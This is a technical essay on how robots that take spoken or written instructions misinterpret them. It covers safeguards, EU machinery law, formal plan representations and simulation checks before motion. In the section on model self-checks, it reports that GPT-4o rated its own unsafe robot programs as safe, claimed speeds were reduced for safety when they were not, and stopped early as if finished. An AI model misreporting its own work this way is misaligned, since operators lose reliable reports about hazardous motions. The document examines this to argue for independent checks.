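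If generated code runs before anybody reads it, the operator gets no more warning than with direct execution, as when Parikka and Pieters' system chose 5 centimeters for "a little down". But if operators know a default in advance, such as a hole depth of 10 millimeters posted on the machine, they can choose it by leaving the value out.

Stopping the robot can also lead to injuries. A robot that stops before moving is usually harmless, but one that stops halfway may leave a bit stuck in the plate or a heavy part hanging from the gripper, which someone then has to go in and fix. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths, 24 of which involved maintenance. The records describe the type of maintenance in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. A robot that often halts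 with an unexplained error could send more people in to do such work, whereas one that asks a question on a screen before the arm moves would not.

### Kinds of misexecution

A misexecution can go wrong in five main ways:

| What goes wrong | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | Told to wipe "the housing", the robot wipes the one beside it, which already has primer on it for gluing | A glued joint that fails months later |
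| Wrong action | Told to clean a hole, the robot uses compressed air when the operator meant a vacuum nozzle | Metal chips in the eyes of someone leaning over the plate |
| Wrong value | The robot drills 20 mm deep when the operator wanted 10 | The bit hits a clamp under the plate and breaks |
| Wrong order | The robot fully tightens one screw of a cover before inserting the other three | The cover sits crooked and its seal leaks |
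| Continuing on a false premise | The operator believes the plate is clamped, but it is loose, and the robot drills anyway | The bit catches the plate and spins it |

The same mistake can do minor or serious damage, depending on what is near the robot's tool. Drilling 10 millimeters too deep may only mark a wooden board under the plate, or it may pierce a hydraulic hose. One mistake can also cause another. If the robot picks the stainless steel plate when the operator meant the aluminum one, the drilling speed will be wrong too.

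Injuries and broken equipment are usually noticed at once, but a defect inside the product may not be. Suppose a robot fits 60 covers an hour, each with four screws, and tightens dry screws to a torque meant for oiled ones. In an eight-hour shift it makes 1,920 weak joints, although every torque reading matches the programmed value. If one of these joints later fails, the person hurt may be a customer.

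### What physical safeguards can stop

The main international standards for industrial robots are ISO 10218-1, which covers the robot, and ISO 10218-2, which covers the complete application and the cell around it. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that ISO published new editions in February 2025. On September 7, 2026, the European Union listed them as harmonized standards, so the law presumes that a manufacturer who follows them meets the safety requirements they cover. The listing is under the 2006 Machinery Directive, which is due to be replaced in January 2027.

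The new editions add cybersecurity requirements and incorporate the rules for robots that share a space with people, which used to be in a separate document. Neither IBF Solutions' account of the changes nor the list of main changes to the first part in ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* includes anything on AI or spoken instructions. Most of these safeguards are meant to work whatever program the robot is running, so the omission matters less than it might seem.

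| Safeguard | Injury at the machine | Damaged equipment | Hidden defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence with a gate that stops the robot when it opens | Keeps people out of reach of the arm | No help inside the fence | No help |
| Emergency stop button | Helps if somebody presses it in time | Helps if somebody presses it in time | Helps only if somebody sees the mistake happening |
| Speed limit | Gives people more time to move away | Makes collisions gentler | No help |
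| Force and pressure limits | Reduce injuries from contact | May stop the arm after it hits something | No help |

A fence protects people even when the robot does the wrong thing, such as drilling the wrong plate, because it keeps them out of the arm's reach. But fences don't suit some of the jobs that make spoken instructions attractive, such as handing over parts or working beside someone on a repair.

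Emergency stops depend on human reactions. The standard's reduced-speed function limits the robot to 250 millimeters per second. At that speed, a drill bit 3 centimeters above a plate reaches it in 0.12 seconds, which is less time than most people need to react. Drilling is slower, but a 6-millimeter bit can still cut about 7 millimeters into aluminum every second, so the plate is already ruined if an operator takes one second to realize that the bit is in the wrong place.

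The standards reflect this weakness. By default, the emergency stop needs a reliability rating of "c", while a protective stop, which sensors can trigger without a person, needs the stricter "d". European law also treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards.

Force limits allow some contact between robots and people but aim to prevent injury. ISO 10218-2 sets separate limits for force and pressure, because the same push does much more damage when it is concentrated on a small point. Pressure is force divided by area, so a push of 100 newtons through a padded surface of 10 square centimeters gives 10 newtons per square centimeter, but through a screwdriver tip of 1 square millimeter it gives 10,000.

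Misinterpreting an instruction can make a robot's force limit unsafe by changing the tool it holds. If engineers checked the robot with a padded gripper, and it later misreads an instruction and picks up a screwdriver, the old limit may no longer protect people. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes tests by the German Aerospace Center in which a lightweight robot struck materials such as lamb tissue and artificial skin, in some cases with a screwdriver, a knife or a needle. Without collision detection, the robot penetrated deep into soft tissue.

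None of these safeguards would stop a robot from drilling a hole in the wrong corner of a plate, because the gate is shut, the arm is within its speed limit, and the thrust on the bit is normal for drilling. The safeguards have no information about where the hole should be, and they were not designed to prevent scrap. The Robot Report describes the safeguarding in ISO 10218-2 as a way to make work safer for personnel.

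The premise that nothing reliably stops a harmful execution is therefore weak for injuries inside a well-designed cell, where several safeguards work independently of the interpreter. It is stronger for damaged equipment. Physical safeguards mostly can't be relied on to prevent hidden defects, so other protection is needed, such as simulation before the robot moves or inspection afterwards. Inspection can keep a bad part from reaching a customer, but only after the plate has been ruined.

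### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Directive on January 20, 2027. Its safety requirements cover the design and construction of machines, including their software, and several apply directly to machines that make choices without reporting them.

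When one control can trigger several actions, the machine must clearly display the action it is about to perform and ask for confirmation "where necessary". Lawmakers probably had buttons and touchscreens in mind, but a microphone that accepts any sentence can trigger more actions than any button. If a microphone counts as a control device, a drilling robot that acts on speech without displaying its interpretation would be hard to reconcile with this rule, although "where necessary" leaves manufacturers some room to argue.

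The Regulation also requires that people can set off a hazardous action only deliberately. A keyword-spotting program that started the drill on hearing "the drill is missing" would violate this requirement. The operator must be able to make sure from each control position that nobody is in danger, unless the machine prevents a start while someone is in the danger zone or gives a warning before it starts. This is awkward for voice control, because a person giving orders through a headset could be standing anywhere.

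Other requirements apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying degrees of autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine must tell operators "what it is going to do and why", which is nearly the opposite of executing an instruction directly. It also must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. This limit would not prevent a robot from drilling a hole in the wrong place if drilling was its task and the plate was within its permitted area. It is also unclear whether the wording covers a robot whose language model stays fixed after it leaves the factory, since a fixed model does not obviously evolve.

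A spoken instruction can give a robot a job that nobody considered when the machine was designed. The Regulation calls major changes, including digital ones, "substantial modification", but few instructions would qualify. The manufacturer must not have planned for the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changes to the safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. A manufacturer that sells a robot as programmable by conversation has arguably planned for new tasks. This puts a heavy burden on the original risk assessment, which must cover the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse.

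The rules on AI are still changing. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's general AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. Under the adopted text, the European Commission has until August 2, 2028, to bring the new requirements into effect. They will cover AI systems that are high-risk because they are safety components of a machine or are themselves products under the Regulation. EUROGIP's examples of AI that affects safety include collision avoidance and a camera system that detects people. Software that interprets an instruction such as "drill a hole" may fall outside the new requirements because it has a different job, even though its mistakes can hurt someone.

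The Machinery Regulation largely does not cover hidden defects. It defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, and an exposed person as someone in the danger zone in or around the machine. The customer with the badly fastened cover is outside that zone and so has to rely on product-safety law and the factory's own quality checks.

### Accident evidence

Robots were injuring people by moving unexpectedly long before anyone could talk to them. Layne found that in 32 of the 41 American deaths, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the victim. In one case, an automatic forklift reactivated and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. The American workplace-safety agency OSHA includes among its examples of typical robot accidents an arm that moved erratically during programming and hit the operator. In another example, a worker accidentally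 tripped a power switch while a colleague was servicing the robot.

*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analyzed 369 robot accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019. It attributed 148 to people entering dangerous places and 35 to "maloperation", a category that combines workers' mistakes with robot malfunctions. In 13 cases, somebody else had operated the robot. Lee and colleagues suggest that vague job descriptions and a lack of communication between workers can lead to this last type of accident. These misunderstandings are between people, but a similar accident might happen if a robot acted on an order from a worker who didn't know where another was standing.

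Investigators traced none of the accidents in these studies to a natural-language instruction. The same is true of the 1,076 claims in the largest collection, *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026). This is some evidence that language instructions have not been a common cause of robot injuries. That is unsurprising, because these records end in 2020 or earlier, before companies began selling most of the current language tools for robots.

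Such an accident would also be hard to identify from the records. The Ohio claims describe each incident in one to three sentences, and for 55% of them the reviewers could not tell whether the robot was in a cage. Layne had to search written descriptions for words such as "robot" because the official injury codes do not single out robots, let alone how someone instructed them. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), which covers 77 accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022, calls for more structured and detailed accounts. Injury records also normally leave out broken drill bits, ruined plates and loose screws, which are probably the most common results of a misinterpreted instruction.

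Even a perfect record with no accidents in it would be hard to interpret without knowing how much people had used these robots. If the chance of an accident in any hour is p, the chance of seeing none in n hours is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a rough upper limit:

p ≈ 3/n

10,000 hours without an accident would still be compatible with a rate of 3 accidents per 10,000 hours. At that rate, a robot that works 2,000 hours a year would average more than one accident every two years, which no factory would accept.

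Future investigations will depend on what manufacturers choose to record. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires machines to keep evidence of software changes, and some machines must also keep data on their safety systems' decisions for a year. The regulation does not specifically require a record of the operator's words or of how the software interpreted them. An investigator with only the required data might be able to tell that the arm moved down 5 centimeters, but not that the operator had asked for "a little".

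## Formal representations between words and motion

An intermediate representation is a formal statement of what an instruction means. People or programs can check it before the robot arm moves, and after an accident it is a useful record of how the software interpreted the instruction.

A formal representation has to fix one meaning, show which values are missing and be precise enough for a program to test. Displaying the operator's sentence on a screen does none of this, because "clean it" is as ambiguous in print as in speech. Program code is precise, but it can hide which values the operator left out. For example, Parikka and Pieters' system supplied 5 centimeters for "a little down".

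### The drilling instruction as a plan

Take "Drill a hole at the center of the plate, clean it and put a screw in" once more. Suppose that a camera has found one plate, measuring 200 by 100 millimeters, with no holes in it yet. Software could turn the sentence into this plan:

| Step | Entry | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drill | Part | plate_1 | Camera |
| | Position | 100 mm and 50 mm from the near left corner | "The center", plus the camera's measurements |
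| | Result | hole_1 | This step creates it |
| | Diameter | unknown | |
| | Depth | unknown | |
| | Speed and feed | unknown | |
| 2. Clean | Target | hole_1 or plate_1 | "It" |
| | Method | unknown | |
| | Required cleanness | unknown | |
| 3. Insert screw | Destination | hole_1 | The only hole in the plate |
| | Screw | unknown | |
| | Torque | unknown | |

Only four of the twelve entries have a settled value. A program can search for the word "unknown" and refuse to start, without any knowledge of drilling. It can also check that no step uses hole_1 before the step that creates it. (Liu and Zhang's five types of parameter amount to a shorter version of this form.)

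The cleaning target already has two candidates, so somebody has to choose between them instead of looking up a value.

The last column would expose any value that a language model had made up, but the table can't show that a step is missing. If the screw needs a thread, this plan lacks a thread-cutting operation, yet every entry could still be filled in. To catch that mistake, the representation must also record what each step requires.

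### What each kind makes explicit

A controlled language restricts the grammar and vocabulary of a natural language so that each permitted sentence has one reading. The job might become "Drill hole H1 at the center of plate P1. Clean hole H1. Insert screw S1 into hole H1." The labels remove the doubt about what "it" refers to, but the drilling sentence can still omit the depth unless the grammar requires one.

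In *AI Planning from Natural-Language Instructions for Trustworthy Human-Robot Communication*, Tran, Li and He (2024) tested a controlled language on 335 robot scenarios. Their software found a grammatical structure for every scenario but produced a plan file for only about 74%, a figure that doesn't measure whether the plans were right. One cause of the failures was a component that can't handle personal pronouns, so "clean it" would need rewriting. They also corrected a labeling error by always treating "move" as a verb, but the same rule for "drill" would mislabel the noun in "the drill is missing".

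A semantic frame, which has nothing to do with a coordinate frame, is an action with named roles:

Drilling (object: plate_1, place: center)

"Bore one hole in the middle of the plate" would produce the same frame, so frames handle paraphrases well. Their roles usually reflect what people mention in sentences, so feed and thrust are likely to be absent.

Skills come closer to the machine. A drilling skill might be:

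drill (part, position, diameter, depth, speed, feed)

Engineers often attach conditions to skills as well. *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (2026) treats a skill as abstract until the system knows the robot, object and surroundings. "Pick" then becomes a grasp from the side for a two-fingered gripper or suction from above for a suction cup. The skill model in *Simulation-based Learning of Electrical Cabinet Assembly Using Robot Skills* (2026) includes stop conditions, which for drilling could be a set depth or too much thrust.

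A single skill doesn't specify what should come before or after it, and its parameters may contain ordinary language. In *FEIJOA* (2026), a system for mobile robots, the skill "wipe" takes a written instruction as one of its inputs, so a formal plan could still contain a vague phrase such as "until it's clean."

Plans with preconditions and effects connect the steps. The usual language for them is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One PDDL file describes the available actions, and another lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. For the screw, the action might be:

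- Action: insert screw s into hole h
- Preconditions: h exists, h has a matching thread, h is clean
- Effect: s is in h

A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to the goal, could not use this action on a smooth hole. It would have to add thread cutting or report that no plan exists. But "h is clean" must be either true or false, so somebody must already have decided how clean a hole has to be to count as clean. Classical planning also assumes that actions have predictable results and that nothing else changes the scene. Neither assumption is safe when a bit can break.

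Behavior trees handle failure better. As Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026), in *BTGenBot-2*, explain, a regular signal travels from the root of the tree through its branches, and each action or condition it reaches returns "success", "failure" or "running". The drilling job could be:

Sequence (check clamp, drill, clean, Fallback (insert screw, call operator))

In a behavior tree, a sequence continues only while its steps succeed, and a fallback tries the next option after a failure. The tree doesn't specify what counts as success for each step. If "clean" returns success after two seconds of compressed air, the robot will go on to the screw even when a chip is still in the hole.

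Temporal logic states rules about what must hold over time. Two rules for this job are:

- G (drill turning → clamp closed)
- (¬ insert screw) U (hole clean)

G means "at all times" and U means "until", so the clamp must be closed whenever the drill turns, and no screw may go in until the hole is clean. These rules apply to any plan the robot might follow, so they are good for safety. They are poor instructions for doing the work, because a robot that never switches on its drill still satisfies the clamp rule.

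Software can combine these forms by turning a sentence into frames, matching the frames to skills, using a planner to order the skills, and checking the resulting plan against temporal rules.

### AL and AUTOPASS

Engineers wanted robots to accept something like workshop English long before language models existed. In the 1970s the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory designed a robot language called AL. *Very High Level Language Capabilities* (1974), a chapter of the design, gives the example of an engineer who wants to assemble an engine without programming every motion. She could write:

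INSERT bolt1 IN headhole1 USING TOOL driver WITH TORQUE 10

The system would then work out how to pick up the bolt with the driver and find the hole. It could ask her for any details it could not determine.

AL would get some of the meaning from descriptions of the parts. If a shaft and a hole both had threads and the same diameter, the system would screw the shaft in. The descriptions also recorded the length of a hole, whether it went all the way through the part, and the torque a designer had chosen for each screw. A programmer could therefore write a few lines ordering the robot to tighten every screw of a certain type to the torque chosen for it.

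The command TIGHTEN required a torque, whereas INSERT did not. An outsider still can't tell how much torque the example specifies, because it gives no unit, and 10 newton-meters is almost nine times 10 inch-pounds. A sample program for assembling a water pump uses the torque "hand_tight", which puts a vague term into a formal language. But somebody would have to define the term as a number, which others could then look up and dispute.

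AL resembled English only superficially. An engineer had to use the names bolt1 and headhole1, each tied to a description that somebody had entered, at that time almost entirely by hand. She could not write "put the bolt in" and rely on the system to find a bolt.

IBM's AUTOPASS had similar aims. HOPL's *Autopass*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of programming languages, reproduces the developers' 1977 abstract, which describes "English-like statements" with names familiar to the user. The system connected these statements to motion using a geometric database of the parts and their surroundings, which it updated for each assembly step. The developers chose a level of language that would not require artificial-intelligence problem solving.

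Lozano-Pérez's 1983 survey, *Robot Programming*, found that nobody had implemented a complete system of this type. AL's language for specifying robot motions worked, but the working system never included the part that would turn operations on objects into motions. IBM had implemented only part of one AUTOPASS statement, PLACE. The survey attributed these gaps to weak methods for geometric reasoning and for planning the use of sensors. It also noted that, without existing models of the parts, describing them could take far more effort than writing the robot program directly.

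Modern design files have reduced that effort. *Programming and execution of skill-based human-robot-crane collaborative tasks* (2026) notes that AUTOPASS lacked the geometric constraints that design software now provides, because IBM developed it before the relevant file format became popular. Repairs remain difficult because a design file doesn't show the damage.

### From free text to actions and roles

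Stenmark and Nugues (2013), in *Natural Language Programming of Industrial Robots*, removed the need to write in a special language. Their system, an extension to ABB's robot-programming software, accepts sentences such as "Pick the PCB from the input tray and place it on the fixture." (A PCB is a printed circuit board.)

A parser trained on general English finds the verbs and their roles:

- pick (PCB, input tray)
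- place (it, fixture)

The software then links "it" to the circuit board and matches each phrase to an object in a model of the robot cell, by name if possible and otherwise by type. Each verb maps to a stored skill. Picking, for example, consists of approaching the object, opening the gripper, moving slowly to the grasp position, closing the gripper and drawing back.

The roles came from a general dictionary of verbs, which lists an acquirer, a thing acquired and a seller as the roles for "pick", so the input tray took the role of seller. This seems to have done no harm, because the software only had to find the tray in its model, but such a dictionary is unlikely to include a role for torque.

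Stenmark and Nugues filled the remaining gaps with defaults. The software used grasp positions and spatial relations already stored in the cell's model. If two parts had no stored relation, it created one with an offset of zero, a guess that would be bad for many pairs of parts. But a programmer could see and correct the resulting sequence of steps before running it. The software could also suggest missing steps, such as changing tools between drilling and picking.

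They demonstrated the method on the assembly of an emergency stop button but did not report how often it interpreted sentences correctly. A follow-up, *Describing constraint-based assembly tasks in unstructured natural language* (Stenmark and Malec, 2014), extended the method to counts, conditions and parallel actions. Stenmark and Malec concluded that the bottleneck was a shortage of robot skills with easily adjustable parameters, and that understanding the language was less of a problem.

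### A language model combined with a grammar

In *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models*, Huo, Gnanasambandam and Zhang (2026) compared the accuracy of a language model, a hand-written grammar, and a system that used both. They used 656 robot commands with reference answers in the form of actions and roles. They set aside 66 commands for testing and tuned the language model on the rest.

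In the combined system, the language model first writes an interpretation freely. A second program then replaces synonyms with standard names and checks the actions and roles against a list. If the check fails, the program sends the language model an error message and requests another answer, up to a fixed number of attempts. If no answer passes, the system outputs an empty list of actions.

The published percentages correspond to these counts out of 66:

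| System | Exact match with the reference | Valid output that differs | No usable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned language model | 24 (36.4%) | 25 | 17 |
| Grammar alone | 14 (21.2%) | 33 | 19 |
| Both combined | 32 (48.5%) | 18 | 16 (24.2%) |

Without tuning, the language model produced no exact matches. Adding the grammar to the tuned model produced eight more exact matches but made only one of the unusable outputs usable. With so few test commands, the 48.5% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the combined system is probably better than the tuned model alone, but how much better is uncertain.

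An empty list is the safest failure in the table because the robot stays still, but it doesn't show the operator which word caused the trouble. The 18 valid outputs that differ from the reference are more worrying because a robot could act on them.

Some of these differences may be trivial. Huo and colleagues also scored partial agreement by dividing the number of entries that the output and the reference share by the number that appear in either:

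similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Eleven of the 18 outputs scored at least 75%, but the formula gives every entry the same weight. If a drilling plan has eight entries and only the depth is wrong, the correct and incorrect versions share seven of nine distinct entries, for a similarity of 78%, even though the wrong depth could send the bit through a coolant channel.

An exact match also does not prove that the interpretation is right. For the command "take the laptop and the book on the table on the couch", the paper's reference answer moves the laptop to the couch but does not mention the book. A system that reproduced this answer would get full marks without moving the book.

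The commands are not industrial, as the laptop and couch suggest, and Huo and colleagues call for a factory dataset. The language model was small, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The results are fair evidence that a grammar can improve a weak model's output, but poor evidence of how accurately a current system would interpret workshop orders.

### Why a valid format can carry the wrong meaning

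Constrained decoding guarantees the format of a language model's output by blocking, at each step, every continuation that the format does not allow. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), this method raised the rate of valid output in five small models from between 79% and 93% to 100%. It did not correct output that misinterpreted the instruction, for example by omitting a required action.

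The gap also appears in larger models. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models on extracting information into a fixed format. Every model produced valid output more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Enforcing the format for three of the models changed the share of correct values by only −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

A format check on a drilling plan can establish that the depth is a positive number of millimeters, so both 10 and 20 pass. A check against the plate's thickness might reject 20, but it could not show that the operator wanted 8.

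People make the same kind of mistake in formal languages. The water-pump program in AL's design uses two pins to line up the parts, but its opening lines put pin1 into hole 1 and then pin1 into hole 2. This looks like a slip, because later lines refer to pin2. Each line is valid AL, but a program that tracked the location of every part could have detected that pin2 had not been placed. This is a good reason to record effects as well as actions.

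Even a planner's success is limited evidence that the formal problem is correct. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, point out that a PDDL problem may be readable and solvable but have the wrong starting situation, goal or objects. If the software wrongly records that the hole already has a thread, the planner will correctly leave out thread cutting, and the screw won't go in. Rosa and colleagues found that planning success was often higher than agreement with the reference problem, even with the much stronger GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

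### Objections and replies

A fixed list of actions will eventually lack one that a job needs. An operator might ask a robot to deburr a hole when its list contains only drilling, cleaning and inserting screws. A fixed list is useful in one respect, because the software can report that it has no such skill. Leaving "deburr" out of the formal vocabulary also does little harm if the robot couldn't do it anyway, which is consistent with Stenmark and Malec's conclusion about the shortage of skills.

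Software may misrepresent the request by forcing it into the nearest available form. It might treat deburring as cleaning, or keep the action and drop a restriction. Huo and colleagues' system tries to keep valid actions while discarding roles it does not expect. If a drilling action had no role for a maximum depth, the system could drop "but don't go deeper than 10 millimeters" and leave a plan that looked complete. Software should therefore stop when it can't represent part of an order.

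Vocabularies can also grow. *Generating Grammars for Natural Language Understanding from Knowledge about Actions and Objects*, by Perzylo, Griffiths and colleagues, describes a system that builds its grammar from a database of the robot's tasks and objects, so developers can regenerate the grammar after adding a task. *SkillComposer* (2026) describes software that finds reusable skills in programs that users have accepted. But a larger vocabulary gives each sentence more possible readings. Huo and colleagues had this problem when they merged rules written for separate sentences into one grammar, and accuracy fell.

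Required entries create a different problem. When a programmer left the torque out of AL's TIGHTEN command, the statement was incomplete, but a language model that must fill in a torque can make up a number. *ExtractBench* (2026), discussing long and complicated forms, suggests that enforced formats may make this worse, because a model that is free to depart from the format can skip a difficult entry or leave it empty.

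The remedy is to allow "unknown" as a value for every entry and to prevent the robot from moving until somebody has replaced it. Designers have to provide this option explicitly. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) asked language models to translate goals for testing video games. With an early prompt, the models often invented a formal goal for a request that the planning language could not express. The researchers then told the models how to decline a request and listed reasons for declining, including ambiguity. In the final test, six models still invented a goal for 2 to 4 of the 45 inexpressible requests (4% to 9%).

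An option to decline reduces invention but does not eliminate it, so other safeguards are still needed. *MOMO* (2026) describes a system in which the language model can only choose functions that a developer has written and tested, each with limits on its parameters. A depth limit of 12 millimeters would block an invented depth of 20 millimeters, but not an invented depth of 10 where 5 was right. *GTA-2* (2026) describes a system that first writes a skill with empty placeholders, which software then fills with numbers automatically. A factory could add a check between these two stages, requiring the depth to come from a drawing or a person.

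The most serious objection is that the translation into the representation can be wrong, so that every later check examines the wrong plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that language models wrote valid PDDL more than 96% of the time on one benchmark but captured the right meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases. The survey also describes a circularity, in that proving a formal statement correct requires another correct formal statement to compare it with. A language model may not be a reliable judge either. In a preliminary experiment in *Text2World* (2025), a model looking for errors of meaning in PDDL was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

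Those models are old by the standards of late 2026. The difficulty also depends heavily on how much the model has to translate. Balyo and colleagues' six models were right on 92% to 96% of 90 requests. The models had to write only the goal, because experts had already described the possible actions and the game could supply the starting situation. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but a factory can divide the work the same way. Engineers write the skills and their preconditions once, cameras and records supply the current state, and the language model translates only what the operator wants.

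A robot that executes instructions directly, without a formal representation, can still mistranslate them. It also has to choose one hole and one depth, and if it chooses wrongly, there is no entry for anyone to correct. A plan at least records a mistaken depth of 20 millimeters before the drill starts.

That helps only if somebody at the machine can read the plan, and few operators read PDDL. The software might instead use the plan's entries to display "6 mm hole, 20 mm deep, center of the left plate". If a language model paraphrased the operator's sentence for the display, the screen could show the right depth while the plan contained the wrong one.

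## Tests before motion and questions to the operator

A plan to drill a hole 20 millimeters deep can be wrong because the bit would hit a clamp under the plate or because the operator wanted a depth of 10 millimeters. Software can detect the collision by running the plan in a simulation, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings, but it has to ask the operator or check a document to learn the intended depth.

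| Mistake in the plan | Simulation | A question to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| The bit will hit a clamp | Reveals it if the model includes the clamp | Helps only if the operator thinks of the clamp |
| The arm can't reach the target | Reveals it | Rarely helps |
| The robot has chosen the wrong one of three holes | Misses it | Settles it |
| The hole is deeper than the operator wants | Misses it unless the bit hits something | Settles it if the operator knows the depth |
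| The torque is for dry screws, but these are oiled | Misses it if the model also assumes dry screws | Helps if the operator checks the screws |

A robot that interprets "upper right" from the wrong side of the table will drill in the opposite corner of the plate. A simulation will not reveal the mistake, because the arm reaches the corner, nothing collides and the bit goes cleanly through the metal. The software could catch it by comparing the result with a drawing, but one-off jobs often have no drawing.

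### Running a generated program in simulation

*Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system that writes programs for ABB robots from descriptions in ordinary language. ABB's robots use their own programming language, RAPID, which general language models often get wrong. The system therefore searches ABB's reference manual and 106 working examples from a vehicle manufacturer, and gives the model the relevant passages. It then runs the program in ABB's simulator, RobotStudio, and sends any faults back to the model for correction.

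Without the reference material, the model wrote five complete programs, but only one passed a content check. The others had faults such as instructions that do not exist in RAPID. With the reference material, all 21 programs had a valid structure. But the researchers recorded a closer review of 10 programs and found that 4 needed correction because of problems such as missing tools, unsafe movements and excessive speed.

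The reference material probably helped, but less than an increase from 1 of 5 to 21 of 21 would suggest. Those figures come from different checks, and the five programs written without references were also structurally complete. Comparing 1 of 5 with 6 of 10 is fairer, though the two sets of programs still differ.

In a larger study, *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation*, Fares and Herbold (2025) asked a language model to edit movement routines from a German manufacturer and used a rule-based program to check the edited text. The model was right about 99% of the time when it changed a value such as a speed. With several attempts allowed, it was right about 91% of the time when it added an offset (a shift from a stored position). Accuracy fell to between 77% and 83% when it had to reverse a whole movement. Rules like these can confirm that an offset is in the correct place and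 format, but the right size may depend on the object the robot is holding.

Zhou and colleagues' clearest example involves an offset of the wrong size. A simulated robot with a suction cup moved boxes from a conveyor to a pallet. For an orange box 100 millimeters tall, an offset of 40 millimeters put the release point 40 millimeters above the top of the box. The program then used the same offset for a green box 200 millimeters tall. Relative to the top of the green box, the release point was at:

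40 − (200 − 100) = −60 mm

The tool was therefore 60 millimeters inside the box when the suction switched off, and the box did not come free. The correct offset was:

40 + (200 − 100) = 140 mm

The program was valid RAPID, and the arm could reach every target. Reviewing the text caught only part of the problem because the review did not model how the suction cup and the box fit together. In the simulation, the software read the suction signal and the box's position, and accepted a placement only if the box stopped moving with the tool and stayed near its intended place on the pallet.

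Asking the operator would have been a poor way to find this fault. Someone who says "now do the green ones" has no reason to think about release heights, and if asked, might not know whether 40 millimeters was right. The simulation also did not match reality exactly, since a real suction cup can't enter a solid box. A physical robot would probably have pushed the box down against the pallet.

Some faults appear only after several repetitions. Zhou and colleagues also had the system build pyramids of 14 boxes. It succeeded with the orange boxes on its first attempt, after reading their dimensions from the simulator. The green boxes went on a different pallet, and the first two attempts failed because some positions were out of reach. The third attempt placed six boxes before one of the robot's wrist joints went out of range. A later version placed all 14. A simulation should run the whole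 job, because a test that stopped after one box would have missed the wrist problem.

All of this took place in one simulated cell. People prepared its layout, tools and signals beforehand and confirmed the final results. A repair job seldom comes with such a model, and a simulation can't detect a collision with a hydraulic hose that nobody has added to it.

### Why a model should not check its own motions

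Kim, White and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCritics*, built five automatic checks that examine a simulated movement instead of the program text:

| Check | What triggers a warning or an error |
|---|---|
| Space | The arm sweeps through more than half of its allowed workspace, or leaves it |
| Collision | The gripper comes too close to an object or enters it |
| Speed | Part of the arm moves faster than a recommended or maximum speed |
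| Gripper direction | The gripper moves quickly in the direction its fingers point, so it could spear someone |
| Pinch points | Two parts of the arm come close enough to trap a hand |

When a check finds a problem, the user can press a button that sends an explanation to the language model, which then rewrites the program.

Before testing the checks with users, the researchers put the same rules in GPT-4o's instructions and told it to review its own work. It often rated its programs as safe when they contained collisions or excessive speeds. In one case its output described the speed as reduced for safety, but the movement was still unsafe. Across three tasks, its programs scored an average of 6.3 out of 10, compared with 7.7 when the separate checks examined the movement. The separate checks also led to more attempts per task, five instead of an average of 2.3, which may explain part of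 the difference. Without them, however, GPT-4o stopped early because it wrongly classed its work as finished, so the extra attempts are partly a benefit of checking. Neither method reliably removed pinch points.

In the main study, 18 people programmed a robot arm by chatting with the model. Only some of them had access to the checks.

| Task | Average score with checks | Average score without checks | Statistically significant? |
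|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.78 | 5.56 | Yes |
| Sorting | 6.67 | 5.44 | Yes |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.56 | 3.89 | No |

The scores came from the same five checks that one group could use while working. Each check gave 2 points for no problem, 1 for a warning and 0 for an error. The results therefore show that people could use the warnings to remove the faults that triggered them, but they are weaker evidence that the programs became safer in other respects. The scores also do not measure whether the robot finished the job, so a robot that barely moves can score well on speed, space and collisions. One participant described a robot that got stuck trying to avoid an object it could have moved over.

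One system can use both simulation and questions. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (Hong, Wei and Zhang, 2026) presents a kitchen robot that asks which cup to use if the instruction fits two. The robot can look at the scene and ask questions before it has identified the cup, but it cannot move its arm, and it stops if the answer doesn't make clear which cup is meant. Once it has identified the cup, the software rejects values outside fixed limits and checks the full movement for collisions and reach.

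Hong and colleagues' robot succeeded in 60% of trials on its hardest pouring task, compared with 10% for a fixed script, although the script did slightly better on the easiest task. The researchers ran only ten trials per task. Their check covers the arm's movement but not how the liquid will flow. In drilling, the bit's path could pass a similar check that does not cover where the chips will go.

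### When a question is worth its cost

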